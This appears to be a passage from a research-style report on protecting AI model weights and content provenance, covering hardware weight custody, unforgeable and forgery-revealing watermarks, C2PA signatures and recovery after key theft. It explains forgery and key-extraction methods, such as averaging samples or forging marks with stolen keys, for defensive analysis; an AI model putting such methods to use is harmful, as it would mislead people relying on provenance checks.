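Anthropic's 2025 announcement described more than 100 security measures, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic said the measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Such descriptions are useful, but outsiders can't verify most of them. The descriptions also focus on keeping weights secret and give little indication of how a company would show that a harmful text came from a stolen copy.

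The best-known leaks involved people who had been given the weights. Meta's first Llama model spread online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models. He said the leaked copy was watermarked but didn't explain how. No leading developer seems to have publicly confirmed that hackers took the weights of its newest model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a company may not notice the theft or may keep it secret.

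### Locking the weights to approved hardware

The leak from Mistral's customer illustrates a problem that is becoming more common. Some customers want to run valuable models on their own computers, where the developer can't control what happens to the weights. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard meant to solve this. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

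1. The customer receives the weights in encrypted form.
2. The customer's machine asks a separate service, the key broker, for the decryption key, and the broker replies with a random challenge that works only once.
3. The machine's processor signs a report that includes the challenge and a "measurement", a code that identifies the exact software running in a protected part of the machine.
4. The broker checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a list that the developer has approved.
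5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that software can read it.

The machine must also renew its permission regularly, and is supposed to erase the key and stop if it can't. A developer could also use the measurement to make watermarks harder to avoid, by approving only software that adds them. A customer who removed the watermarking step would then not receive the key to the weights. The watermark key would have to be in the customer's protected software too, or on a server that the software contacts for every word.

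The standard is still an early version. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a current type of Nvidia processor and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much more limited, and Pogorelec points out that it uses invented hardware reports and a placeholder key. All 91 public tests pass, but they check the software's logic and do not verify graphics processors. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, who explained the standard in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, calls the tests a self-check and not an independent certification.

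Siddique also acknowledges that a measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. An approved program with a function that exports the weights can still export them. The Pixel forgeries exploited a similar gap, since all the evidence about the phone was accurate even though an attacker controlled the phone.

The standard also relies on signing keys inside the processors. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware through physical attacks, and Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the processor made it or a thief did with an extracted key. A customer with physical access to the machine might therefore extract the key, forge a report, obtain the decryption key and copy the weights. If the developer had trained its watermark into those weights, the stolen signing key would also let the customer produce text or images marked as the developer's.

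## Can watermarks be designed to resist or reveal forgery?

Several research groups have designed watermarks that outsiders should not be able to forge, however many marked samples they collect. Another design is meant to make copies of its mark recognisable, on the assumption that people will copy it. Each design still has at least one secret that a thief could use to forge the mark, but some stay secure after thefts that would let someone forge a watermark like Claude's or Gemini's.

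### What "unforgeable" means

A watermark is unforgeable if nobody without the secret key can feasibly make new content that passes the detector. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, write this promise as

Pr[Detect*ₖ*(*x*) > *τ* and *x* ∉ *Q*] ≤ negl(*λ*)

Here *x* is the forger's content, *k* is the key, *τ* is the detector's threshold, and *Q* is everything the provider's model has produced for the forger. The forger can request as many marked samples as a realistic amount of computing allows. *λ* measures security and grows with the length of the key, and negl(*λ*) is a probability that shrinks extremely fast as *λ* grows.

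A low false alarm rate is a much weaker guarantee than unforgeability. It covers people who write without any knowledge of the key. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) points out that this excludes anyone who has seen watermarked text.

Unforgeability also assumes that the forger does not have *k*. A thief who has *k* can run the provider's own marking program, and no mathematical proof covers that case. The designs below differ in what a thief would have to steal.

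| Design | Theft that doesn't help a forger | Theft that does |
|---|---|---|
| Signature hidden in text | The detector | The signing key |
| One of several keys, chosen at random | None | Any one of the keys |
| Image watermark with a cryptographic proof | The detector, if the checker also requires the proof | The provider's secret key |
| Image watermark that records what the picture shows | The image generator's weights | The network that summarises pictures |

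### Hiding a signature in text

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, describe a text watermark whose detector contains no secret. The provider makes the text in four steps:

1. The model writes a short opening block in the usual way.
2. The provider signs a hash of that block with its signing key, adds some error-correcting bits, and scrambles the result so that it looks random.
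3. The model writes another block, and a hash function turns this block into a 0 or a 1. If the result differs from the next bit of the scrambled signature, the model discards the block and tries again.
4. The model repeats step 3 until the text contains the whole signature.

Each attempt has about a 50% chance of giving the right bit, so a block takes two attempts on average. To check a text, a program hashes the blocks, reassembles the signature and verifies it with the public key. A newspaper could do this itself, without showing a confidential document to the AI company. Fairoze and colleagues also mention court cases, where a company accused of generating harmful text should not be the only one able to test it.

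Someone who broke into the newspaper would find only the public key. The provider keeps the signing key and uses it once per passage rather than for every word, so it could presumably be stored in a hardware security module. An intruder might still get the module to sign text of their choice, and a thief who copied the signing key could mark anything.

The main drawback is that the watermark needs a long text. If each block has *ℓ* tokens and the signature with its error correction takes *n* bits, one signature needs *ℓ* + *ℓn* tokens. With blocks of 8 tokens and 400 bits, that is 3,208 tokens, or about 2,400 words. The provider can roughly halve the length by putting two bits into each block, but each block then takes about four attempts. Very short blocks don't work well because sometimes only one continuation fits, and its hash may give the wrong bit. With error correction, the provider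 can leave a limited number of these bits wrong.

The signature is also fragile. The hash of each block depends on all the blocks before it, so changing one word flips about half of the later bits. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only if an unbroken run of 2(*ℓ* + *ℓn*) tokens survives, or 6,416 tokens in this example.

The proof of unforgeability leaves a practical gap. The signature covers only the opening block, and anyone with the public key can extract the signature from a genuine text. A forger could presumably keep the opening and have another model write a new continuation that encodes the same signature. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that a forgery must share one block with genuine text. A longer opening block would force the forger to keep more of the original.

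*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses separate neural networks to add and detect the mark. The aim is to make it hard for someone with the detector to work out how to add the mark. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) lists this design among those with no cryptographic guarantee.

### Why surviving edits conflicts with resisting forgery

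No watermark can fully resist forgery and also survive trivial edits. Suppose a user corrects a typo in marked text, producing a version the model never wrote. If the detector still finds the watermark, the corrected text counts as a forgery under the formula above. If it doesn't, the watermark has not survived a trivial edit.

Lin and colleagues resolve this by changing the definition so that a text should pass only if it is close to something the model wrote. A forgery is then a text that passes without being close to any genuine output.

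An ordinary signature can't do this because any edit invalidates it. Lin and colleagues use a special hash, *h*, that lets a program compare two hashes and tell whether the texts differ in only a small share of places. The provider signs the special hash of each block *y*:

*s* = (*h*(*y*), Sign(*k*, *h*(*y*)))

It then hides *s* in the next block of text. The detector recovers *s*, verifies the signature, and compares *h*(*y*) with the hash of the preceding block. A forger can't alter *h*(*y*) without invalidating the signature, and can't reuse it for a very different block because the comparison would fail.

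A small edit, such as changing "safe" to "unsafe" in medical advice, can reverse a text's meaning. Lin and colleagues' detector would accept the edited text, but it could also reconstruct the original wording from the hash, so a reader who saw both versions would know what the model had written. Revealing the original wording is a better way to handle such edits than trying to make the detector reject them.

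So far the design exists only as a mathematical construction. It handles substitutions but not insertions or deletions, so adding one word near the beginning could shift all the later blocks. The hidden signature takes up space in proportion to the text it protects. The version with a public detector tolerates a smaller share of changes than the version with a secret one.

The same conflict exists for images. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* presents one image watermark that is provably unforgeable but survives few edits. A second design would survive more edits by signing a numerical summary of the picture's content. But attackers can alter a picture so that current software gives it the same summary as a different picture, and the signature would fit both. Better image models resisted this slightly more, so the design may become practical.

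### Choosing among several keys at random

Aremu and colleagues try to protect existing watermarks from people who learn them from samples. The provider has several keys and picks one at random for each request. Its detector checks the content against every key and classifies it as genuine if exactly one matches, as not the provider's if none match, and as forged if two or more match.

Marking different outputs with different keys helps reveal forgery because a forger who collects samples doesn't know which key marked which sample. The forger learns a mixture of all the patterns, and text written with that mixture tends to match several keys or none, instead of just one.

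Suppose a forgery matches each of *r* keys independently with probability *p*. The chance that it matches exactly one is

*rp*(1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/*r*)^(*r* − 1)

The right-hand side is the maximum, reached when *p* = 1/*r*, and is 42% for four keys. The paper's introduction gives the limit as 1/*r*, or 25%, but the theorem supports only the higher figure. Adding more keys helps little, because the limit never falls below about 37%.

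Real forgers did worse than this limit because they could not aim for exactly one match. Aremu and colleagues tested four versions of the red-green watermark on harmful text, giving forgers 10,000 samples. The forgers succeeded 56–80% of the time when the provider used one key and 15–26% when it used four. When the provider also varied the version of the watermark, the success rate fell to 9–13%. For images with the Tree-Ring watermark, averaging many samples worked every time against one key but only 2% of the time against four.

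The method does not protect against copying from a single item, because each item carries only one key's mark. A forger who averaged only five images succeeded 45% of the time. Someone who changes a few words in a genuine text should also pass. A forger who can sort the samples by key can learn one pattern at a time. With 5,000 correctly labelled samples per key, a program identified the key 92% of the time, and 65% of the forgeries succeeded. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that few attackers would have so many labels.

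A thief with one stolen key can defeat the method by marking a text with it, because the detector then finds exactly one match and reports the text as genuine. The thief could also take a genuine text marked with another key and change some words to add the stolen key's mark. The detector would then find two matches and wrongly report the provider's own output as a forgery. A thief with all the keys could do this to any genuine text, and could also vary the key between forgeries to make them look like normal output. The provider probably stores the keys together, so a thief might get them all in one break-in.

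### Adding a proof to an image watermark

PP-Mark, which Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, published in October, is an attempt to let anyone check an image watermark without helping forgers. The provider hashes the prompt, the random seed, the model's name and the image size into a number *c*, then combines this with a secret key *k*:

*b* = H(*c*, *k*)

The number *b* determines a pattern that the provider adds to the noise from which the image is generated. The provider publishes *b* with the image, so anyone can estimate that noise, look for the pattern and calculate a score.

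PP-Mark's score alone is not safe against forgery once the detector is public. Ko and Kim gave attackers full access to seven watermark detectors and let them make tiny changes to photographs until the photographs passed as watermarked. Every attack succeeded against the six other watermarks. For PP-Mark, 76% of the forgeries passed the score check for one image model and 11% for another.

PP-Mark therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, a file that proves someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The proof shows that whoever made it knew a key that gives *b*, and that the recorded noise pattern follows from *b*. It also includes a hash of the finished image, so nobody can attach the proof to another image. The strict check requires both a high score and a valid proof, and it rejected every forgery in the tests.

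The strict check fails if even one pixel changes. For compressed or cropped copies, a checker has to use the score instead, which still worked for 94% of heavily compressed images and 87% of cropped ones. Ko and Kim estimate that a proof takes about 17 seconds to make, and it adds 2.8 megabytes that can get lost like any other metadata. They acknowledge that an ordinary signature on the image's hash is "simpler and preferable" when the checker trusts the signer and has the exact file. PP-Mark adds evidence that the provider used the watermark. When an authorised signer signed 100 unmarked images, all the signatures were valid, but PP-Mark accepted none of the images.

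Ko and Kim report that marks copied from another picture passed the score test at most 2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copied marks were made by Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, not PP-Mark. Someone who copied a genuine PP-Mark pattern along with its *b* might pass the score test much more often, though the strict check would detect that the proof belonged to another image.

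The other weakness is that the proof doesn't identify the provider. A forger could choose a new key, compute a new *b* from it and prove that the two match. Ko and Kim's security theorem therefore assumes that the checker already knows which *b* the provider claimed. If the checker gets *b* from a signed record, a thief who stole the signing key could presumably substitute a different one. Ko and Kim tested a thief with such a key, and the strict check rejected all 100 forgeries, but that thief made up values of *b* at random without first choosing a key that would produce them.

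Ko and Kim acknowledge that if *k* itself leaks, a thief can make valid proofs in the provider's name. They recommend changing keys regularly and keeping a public revocation list.

### Making a copied watermark recognisable

A detector that only rejects a forgery treats it like any unmarked picture, so the provider doesn't learn of the attempt. *Reject and Report*, published in November 2026, proposes a watermark, Tripwire-WM, that both rejects and reports forgeries.

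An image generator's starting noise is a long list of positive and negative numbers. In some existing watermarks, the plus and minus signs carry the mark and the sizes of the numbers carry nothing. Tripwire-WM uses the sizes to store a description of the picture:

1. The generator makes a draft image from the prompt.
2. A secret neural network summarises what the draft shows in 128 bits.
3. The provider writes the summary into the sizes of the noise, without changing their overall distribution.
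4. The generator makes the final image from this noise.

The detector recovers the noise, reads the summary in it and compares that with a new summary of the picture it is checking. A forger who copies the noise also copies the original picture's summary. If the mark came from a picture of a dog and the forgery shows a politician, the summaries won't match.

If the mark is present, the detector accepts the picture when the summaries match and reports a forgery when they clearly differ. If there is no mark, it labels the picture unwatermarked. If heavy editing has made the summary unreadable, it labels the picture unverified rather than forged.

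The table shows results for forgers who had the provider's own image model, the most favourable case for them. The ranges cover two underlying watermarks.

| Forgery | Accepted without Tripwire-WM | Accepted with it | Reported as forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark copied onto a real photograph | 99–100% | 0% | 100% |
| New picture made from copied noise, everyday captions | 96–97% | 1–2% | 94% |
| New picture made from copied noise, prompts written for Stable Diffusion | 92–95% | 11–13% | 78–82% |

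Tripwire-WM accepted at least 99% of unedited genuine pictures and wrongly reported at most 1% of genuine pictures as forged, even after blurring or compression. In the same tests, one of the measures that Lee and colleagues proposed for recognising copied noise wrongly reported 97–98% of blurred genuine pictures made from everyday captions as forged. Providers can also use Tripwire-WM to identify which genuine picture the forger copied from, which may help trace the account that requested it. Its main drawback is that it makes each picture twice, which takes about six seconds instead of three.

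The summary is fairly coarse. It distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forgery that shows the same kind of scene can pass. With the prompts written for Stable Diffusion, the detector accepted 4% of forgeries when the old and new prompts were least alike and 24–27% when they were most alike. This is a serious limit for protecting real photographs. The photograph tests paired each mark with a different picture's content, but someone who wanted to discredit a photograph of a protest could ask the service for a picture of a similar protest and copy the mark from that.

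A thief who has Tripwire-WM's secret network can make most forgeries without the watermark key. The thief makes small changes to a new picture until its summary matches the copied summary, and the detector accepted 83% of these forgeries. It accepted 60% when the forger knew only which three public image models the network was built on. An extra check, which slightly regenerates the picture and tests whether its summary changes, stopped all of these attacks, but the attackers had not adapted to it.

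Keeping the network secret also means restricting access to the detector, because a forger could learn about the network by submitting images. Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must let the public check images, so they would at least need to limit how often people could do so.

### When a watermark contradicts a signed record

Providers can also link the watermark to a Content Credential through what C2PA calls a "soft binding". For example, the watermark can hold an identifier that helps a validator find the signed record again after a screenshot has removed it. This link gives attackers another reason to forge watermarks, because copying the identifier onto a fake may make a genuine record appear to belong to the fake. C2PA's specification acknowledges that attackers can create such false matches.

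Without such a link, a valid record and a watermark can contradict each other, as in the mislabelled AI images that Nemecek and colleagues described in March 2026. They called this an "Integrity Clash" and showed how it looks to an ordinary user by submitting the same watermarked AI image three times to the public Content Credentials Verify site, which did not check for the watermark. When the image had no record attached, the site reported no credential. When it had an honest record, the site reported that AI had generated the image, and when it had a misleading one, the site described the image as edited by a person. In the last two cases, the only warning was about the researchers' self-issued certificate.

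Nemecek and colleagues' joint check classifies an image as an "authenticated fake" if it carries an AI watermark but its valid record doesn't mention AI. That classification could be wrong if someone forged the watermark.

Suppose an attacker adds an AI watermark to a real news photograph. This changes the pixels, so the photographer's credential no longer matches the marked copy. A newspaper that receives the copy might crop it and honestly sign it as an edited photograph. The joint check would then classify it as an authenticated fake, although the scene is real and the newspaper's record is true. The contradiction justifies investigating, but it can't show whether the watermark or the newspaper's record is false. The photographer's original file would be much better evidence, especially with a trusted timestamp from before the marked copy appeared.

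An attacker can also avoid the contradiction by removing the watermark from an AI image before signing it. This leaves only the misleading record, a case Nemecek and colleagues consider arguably more dangerous because their check can't detect it.

One proposal is for C2PA to require signing programs to look for an existing watermark before they issue a record. This would stop honest photo editors from accidentally signing misleading records, if they had access to detectors for the main watermarks. But a thief with a stolen signing key could use a program that skips the check.

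## How can trust be restored after a key is stolen?

Suppose a newspaper signs about 100 photographs a day with a single key. The key's certificate took effect on day −200 and expires on day 165. A thief copies the key on day 0 and starts signing fakes on day 10. The newspaper discovers the theft on day 60, and its certificate authority revokes the certificate on day 61. The newspaper then has to work out which of its signed photographs people can still trust.

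### Which photographs survive

| When the photograph was signed | With a trusted timestamp | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Believable | Could be a later fake with a false date |
| Days 0 to 9 | All genuine, but only the thief knows that | Could be a later fake with a false date |
| Days 10 to 60 | Genuine photographs and fakes look the same | Genuine photographs and fakes look the same |
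| From day 61 | Reject | Reject |

Photographs without a trusted timestamp are the hardest to trust, because a picture dated 30 days before the theft may have been made 30 days after it. Other evidence can still show that a photograph predates the theft, such as an identical copy that a news agency archived beforehand.

With timestamps, the newspaper can keep everything before day 0, but it loses the 6,100 genuine photographs from days 0 to 60. A cut-off at day 10 would save 1,000 of them, if anyone knew that the thief had waited ten days.

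Usually nobody knows day 0 either. If the earliest fake that investigators find has a timestamp from day 25, a cut-off at day 25 leaves two weeks of undiscovered fakes looking genuine. The safe cut-off is the last day on which the newspaper can show that only it had the key. If it has no such evidence, the cut-off has to be day −200, and 26,100 genuine photographs lose their proof. Software companies face the same choice of date.

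The newspaper can use its own archive to restore trust in some of its photographs. If it recorded the hash of each picture when signing it, it can sign the list of hashes with a new key and publish it. A picture from day 30 that isn't on the list is then probably a fake. This works only if the thief could not alter the archive and readers trust the newspaper not to leave out pictures it now regrets.

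### Measures that limit the damage

A hardware security module would have prevented the thief from copying the key on day 0. The thief could then have signed only by sending requests to the module, and could not have continued once the newspaper shut them out.

Splitting the key deals with the theft of one machine or the corruption of one employee. In RSA, a common signature method, the signer raises the file's hash to a secret power *d*, keeping only the remainder after division by a public number *N*. The newspaper can choose three numbers that add up to *d* and give each to a different holder. Each holder computes a partial signature, and multiplying the three gives the ordinary one:

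*s* = H(*m*)^*d*₁ × H(*m*)^*d*₂ × H(*m*)^*d*₃ = H(*m*)^*d* (mod *N*)

The holders can sign without reassembling *d*, and a thief with only two of the three shares can't sign. Other versions need only two of the three holders, so signing can continue if one share is lost. If each holder independently had a 1% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of all three shares being stolen that year would be one in a million. However, the risks are not independent if the three servers have the same software and administrator.

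Short-lived certificates limit how long a copied key remains useful. If the newspaper had replaced its key and certificate every week, the thief's copy would have been useless by day 10. But a thief who can also log in as the newspaper can request new certificates.

A forward-secure signature protects the past without a timestamp server. The signer divides time into periods, say days, and computes each day's key from the previous one with a function that is impractical to reverse:

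*k*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*k*ₜ)

A signing device can compute a new private key from the old one each day, then delete the old one. The public key stays the same, and validators check each signature against both the public key and the day number. A thief who copies the private key on day 0 can compute the keys for later days, but not for day −1 or earlier. Signatures numbered day −1 or earlier are therefore still good evidence, unless an old key survived in a backup. The method doesn't show when the theft happened, and it doesn't protect photographs signed afterwards.

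The current version of the C2PA standard, C2PA (2026), permits seven signature algorithms, none of them forward-secure, and relies on timestamps to protect older files. A signer can get an effect similar to forward security by changing keys often and deleting the old ones. The Pixel 10, which uses each key for one picture, is an extreme case.

Public certificate logs address a different failure, in which a certificate authority issues a certificate in somebody's name without their knowledge, as DigiNotar did. Each log is a growing list that anyone can search, so the newspaper can look for certificates it never requested. To keep the operator from changing the list unnoticed, the log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash covers everything. The operator signs this final hash, which would change if any old entry were altered. Proving that a certificate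 is among a million entries takes only about 20 hashes.

Such a log would not have exposed our thief, who used the newspaper's genuine certificate, but a log of signed files could have. If validators accepted only photographs whose hashes were in a public log, the newspaper could have spotted an unfamiliar entry on day 10 instead of day 60. C2PA's rules for checking signatures require neither kind of log. A log of every photograph would also show when and how often people take pictures, which Google has tried to avoid revealing.

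None of these measures reliably stops an attacker who can get the real system to sign, a signing oracle.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Against a signing oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Someone copies the key | Fails while the attacker can send requests |
| Split key | A thief gets one holder's share | Fails if the other holders approve requests automatically |
| Short-lived certificates | A thief keeps using a copied key | Fails while the system keeps renewing its certificate |
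| Forward-secure signatures | A thief backdates signatures | Doesn't help with files signed during the attack |
| Public certificate log | An authority issues a certificate secretly | Fails, because the attacker uses the genuine certificate |

Split keys come closest to solving this problem, provided the holders examine what they sign. People can examine a certificate authority's few most important signatures, but not every photograph. C2PA's security guidance recommends that a signing service check where each request comes from and reject any type of statement that the product doesn't normally make. For example, a camera that never records the photographer's identity should not sign a file that names the photographer. Following this guidance would not have stopped the Nikon or Pixel forgeries, because the statements in those files were of the usual types even though the picture was unusual.

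Counting can help afterwards. If the security module records 61,000 signatures and the newspaper's archive has 60,950 photographs, someone has 50 signatures to explain.

### What C2PA's rules accept

A C2PA validator first looks for a trusted timestamp. If it finds one, it checks whether the newspaper's certificate was valid at that time. Otherwise it uses the current time, so a photograph without a timestamp stops validating on day 165 even if nobody steals the key.

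The validator then looks for evidence of revocation. Take a fake that the thief signed and timestamped on day 30, and a reader who checks it on day 100:

1. The certificate had not expired on day 30, so the fake passes.
2. The thief attached a statement from the certificate authority, dated day 30, that the certificate was good. The authority didn't know about the theft yet, so the statement is authentic. The validator may stop here.
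3. If the validator also contacts the authority, it learns that the certificate was revoked on day 61. Because the timestamp is earlier, the fake is apparently still meant to pass.

Validation fails for the fake only if the authority backdates the revocation to day 30 or earlier and the validator checks the revocation status online. The specification makes that check optional for privacy reasons, and the Nikon case showed that many validators skip it.

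Revocation doesn't reliably stop the thief after day 61 either, because the thief can leave out the authority's statement. A validator that stays offline notes that it skipped the check but can still treat the file as valid, so it can keep accepting new fakes until the certificate expires on day 165. Under the specification, validators treat a certificate as not revoked if it offers no way to check its status.

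The wording of the online check also seems to contain a mistake. It requires the timestamp to fall within the period that the authority's answer covers. An answer fetched on day 100 typically covers only the next few days, so a validator that applied this rule literally would treat the certificate as revoked for a genuine photograph from day −30, even if no key had been stolen. That can't be the intention, because the rule for attached statements allows the statement to be newer than the timestamp, and C2PA's security guidance presents it as a benefit that signatures can be revoked selectively according to their timestamps.

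When a thief has a certificate authority's key, or the stolen certificate has no revocation method, C2PA can change the trust list instead. According to the older security guidance, removing an authority from the list would invalidate every file that depended on it. The current specification also allows a trust list entry to have an end date, after which validators reject new signatures but still accept files with earlier timestamps. Here too, files without timestamps are rejected after the end date, because the validator checks them against the current date.

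All of this depends on the timestamps. Timestamp servers have their own trust list, and the specification does not require validators to check whether a server's certificate has been revoked. A thief with both the newspaper's key and a timestamp server's key could date a fake to day −100. Removing the server from the trust list would stop that, but validators would then use the current date to judge genuine files that relied on its timestamps.

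A second timestamp from a different server would be a sensible backup. A signature's header can hold only one timestamp, but a later record in the same file can hold others, which the validator tries if the first one fails. C2PA's implementation guidance describes such records mainly for devices that were offline when they signed. The backup timestamp must still predate the theft to show that the picture did. If a photographer signs a picture on day −5 and gets a timestamp on day 3, after the theft, the timestamp proves only that the picture existed by day 3.

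The Pixel 10 avoids that delay by making its own timestamps. Lynch and Hanna explain that the phone keeps a trusted clock in a protected area, separate from the clock that the user can change. This helps photographers without a signal, but the signing key and the evidence of when it was used then depend on the same phone.

Recovery takes longer when users trust a certificate directly. A validator may let users keep an "address book" of these certificates, and only the user can remove an entry. If a newspaper had given its partners a certificate it made itself, with no way to revoke it, each partner would have to delete it by hand. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a list of verified publishers' certificates and warns that revoked ones may still appear there, so validators must not accept a certificate just because it is listed.

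C2PA's conformance programme is meant to make thefts less likely. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants must describe how their product generates and stores keys, and each signing certificate records one of two assurance levels. But Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) reported that companies would confirm their own compliance in the first phase, because auditing was complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. An assurance level also can't show whether a particular key has since leaked, because it describes the product's protections.

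Older products are outside the new system. C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026 but lets existing certificates run until they expire. It promises that content signed while such a certificate was valid "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". The promise includes no explicit exception for stolen keys, though C2PA would ideally make one.

### Why a watermark key is harder to replace

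Now suppose the thief stole an AI company's watermark key on day 0. On day 61 the company can start marking new output with a different key. Deciding what to do about the old key is harder, because it marked everything the company's model produced until then. Nobody can recall that content, and an ordinary watermark doesn't show when someone applied it.

If the detector keeps the old key, the thief can go on making fakes that pass for as long as the key is accepted, even for years. If it drops the key, the company can no longer recognise any of its earlier output, and people who used AI to deceive before day 61 become harder to catch. The European Commission's Code of Practice effectively rules out dropping the key, because it requires a replacement detector to find previously marked content.

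A third option is to keep the old key but have the detector report that the key leaked and that content with its mark might be forged. This is honest, and most content with the old mark would still be genuine, because a large AI company produces far more than a forger does. But people mostly check content that somebody has a reason to fake, so an investigator can infer very little about a disputed threat or a scandalous picture from the overall share of genuine content.

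Changing keys regularly limits what a thief can forge. If the company used a new key each month, a thief with only the March key could not mark a text as April output. If a supposed reply discussed news from August but carried the March mark, it would be an obvious fake. The thief could still forge text that plausibly dated from March.

As with separate keys for each user, every extra key raises the risk of an accidental match. With 60 keys, five years' worth, the company would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more genuine text.

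A more basic problem with rotation is that a company using an ordinary watermark has to keep every key it has ever used, because the detector needs the old secrets. A signer, by contrast, can delete last month's private key because validators need only the public one. Someone who breaks into the watermark detector on day 0 could take all the keys, including those from years earlier, so forward security doesn't carry over to these watermarks. It might work for designs that hide a signature in the text, since their detectors contain only a public key.

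The Code requires a company that closes without providing a replacement to make its detector available to the authorities, under confidentiality and security safeguards, so that they can still check old content. The authorities would then presumably be guarding another copy of a secret that someone could use to forge the company's mark.

Some marked content can still be trusted if there is evidence that it existed before the theft. If a newspaper obtained a trusted timestamp for a marked image on day −20, the thief can't have made that exact file with a key stolen on day 0. The Code provides a similar kind of evidence, though perhaps not by design. Anyone who checks content can ask for a signed copy of the result that includes the content's hash and the time. A reader who saved such a result on day −20 can later show that the mark was already there. The reader has to keep the result, because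 the Code requires the company to delete the submitted content immediately after the check.

Images and audio normally carry signed, timestamped metadata as well as a watermark, so an intact file includes its own date. Screenshots and plain text don't. Both methods of dating also depend on the exact file, and copying a text into an email may change its hash.

### Checking a text against the provider's log

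A company can check a text without relying on the watermark key if it keeps a log of what its model wrote. If the text carries the company's watermark but isn't in the log, it may be a forgery.

The company could log a hash of every run of eight consecutive words in each text, because a single hash of the whole text would no longer match if someone added a comma. A 200-word text has 193 such runs, and replacing one word changes at most eight of them, so at least 185 would still match. A thorough paraphrase would leave almost no matches. The hashes should also use a secret key, because otherwise someone who stole the log could test guesses about what people had asked the model to write.

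A text's absence from the log is stronger evidence of forgery when the log is more complete. Suppose the log covers 95% of the company's output, and 90% of genuine texts are still recognisable after editing. About 14.5% of genuine texts would then be missing (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), compared with nearly all forgeries. An investigator who had considered forgery and authenticity equally likely would now put the probability of forgery at about 87% for a missing text. If the log covered only half the output, the probability would be about 65%, which is weak grounds for accusing or clearing anyone.

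Real logs may well be less complete than that. Under the Code, companies that keep a log must let users control what it records and how long the records are kept. They must also limit how long they retain records and securely delete those that have served their purpose. These rules are good for people who discuss their health or their sources with a chatbot, but they weaken the log as evidence. With a 30-day limit, a company that discovers the theft on day 60 has records only from day 30 onwards, so nobody can check the thief's claim that a forgery dates from day 20.

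A match can also mislead because the Code limits these logs to the model's output. A log would show that the model wrote a threat, but not that a user had dictated it.

Finally, the company controls the log and may benefit from denying that its model wrote something, such as dangerous instructions. The company could combine each day's entries into one hash, as certificate logs do, and have an independent server timestamp it. Outsiders allowed to inspect the log could then detect any later deletion or insertion, but they could not tell whether the company had recorded everything in the first place.

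### Disowning genuine content

A known theft also helps people deny things they really signed. Suppose a minister's office signs an embarrassing video on day 20, then learns on day 60 that a thief has had its key since day 0. The office can claim that the thief made the video, and the signature can't disprove this because it would be valid either way.

C2PA's security guidance lists non-repudiation as a principle of its security model, meaning that signers can't plausibly deny their signatures. But the guidance also assumes that attackers don't have the private keys, so the principle fails when a key is stolen. If everyone agreed that the theft happened on day 0, a timestamp from day −20 would disprove the excuse that a thief made the signature. If nobody knows the date, the minister can suggest an earlier one. A signer could even leak a key deliberately to make a denial plausible.

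In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green asked Google to publish its old email-signing keys so that people could plausibly deny that stolen emails were genuine. Mail servers use the signatures made with these keys to filter spam, but thieves can also use them to prove that stolen emails are real. If the old keys were public, anyone could forge an old signature, so it would no longer prove anything. This makes sense for private letters, but not for news photographs or ministers' statements, which are signed so that people can still verify them years later.

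EU law settles part of the question by assigning the burden of proof. Under the eIDAS Regulation on electronic signatures, an organisation can use a "qualified" electronic seal, which requires a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved device to hold the key. Courts presume that the sealed data is intact and came from that organisation, so an organisation that denies it must produce evidence. A qualified timestamp carries a similar presumption about its date. For individuals, a qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and national law decides what happens when somebody denies having signed. German courts, for example, require facts that raise serious doubts that the person signed.

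The regulation also makes revocation take effect when the provider publishes it. If the newspaper had used a qualified seal, the presumption would therefore still cover the fakes from days 10 to 60, and the newspaper would have to prove the theft. That is hard on a victim whose logs may be gone, but it puts the burden on the party best placed to guard the key and notice its misuse.

Most Content Credentials probably don't benefit from this presumption. Being on C2PA's trust list doesn't make a certificate qualified, and the Code of Practice calls only for a digital signature, not a qualified seal. A court can't refuse to consider an ordinary signature just because it's electronic, but it decides for itself how much the signature proves. The person who relies on the photograph will usually have to show that it's genuine.

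A watermark is almost certainly not an electronic signature under these rules, since nobody uses it to sign anything. An employee accused of passing off a chatbot's report as their own could argue that someone forged the watermark with the leaked key, and the employer would then need other evidence, such as drafts or the AI company's log. The AI company could cite the same leak to deny that its model wrote a harmful text, but in that case the log would belong to the company making the denial.
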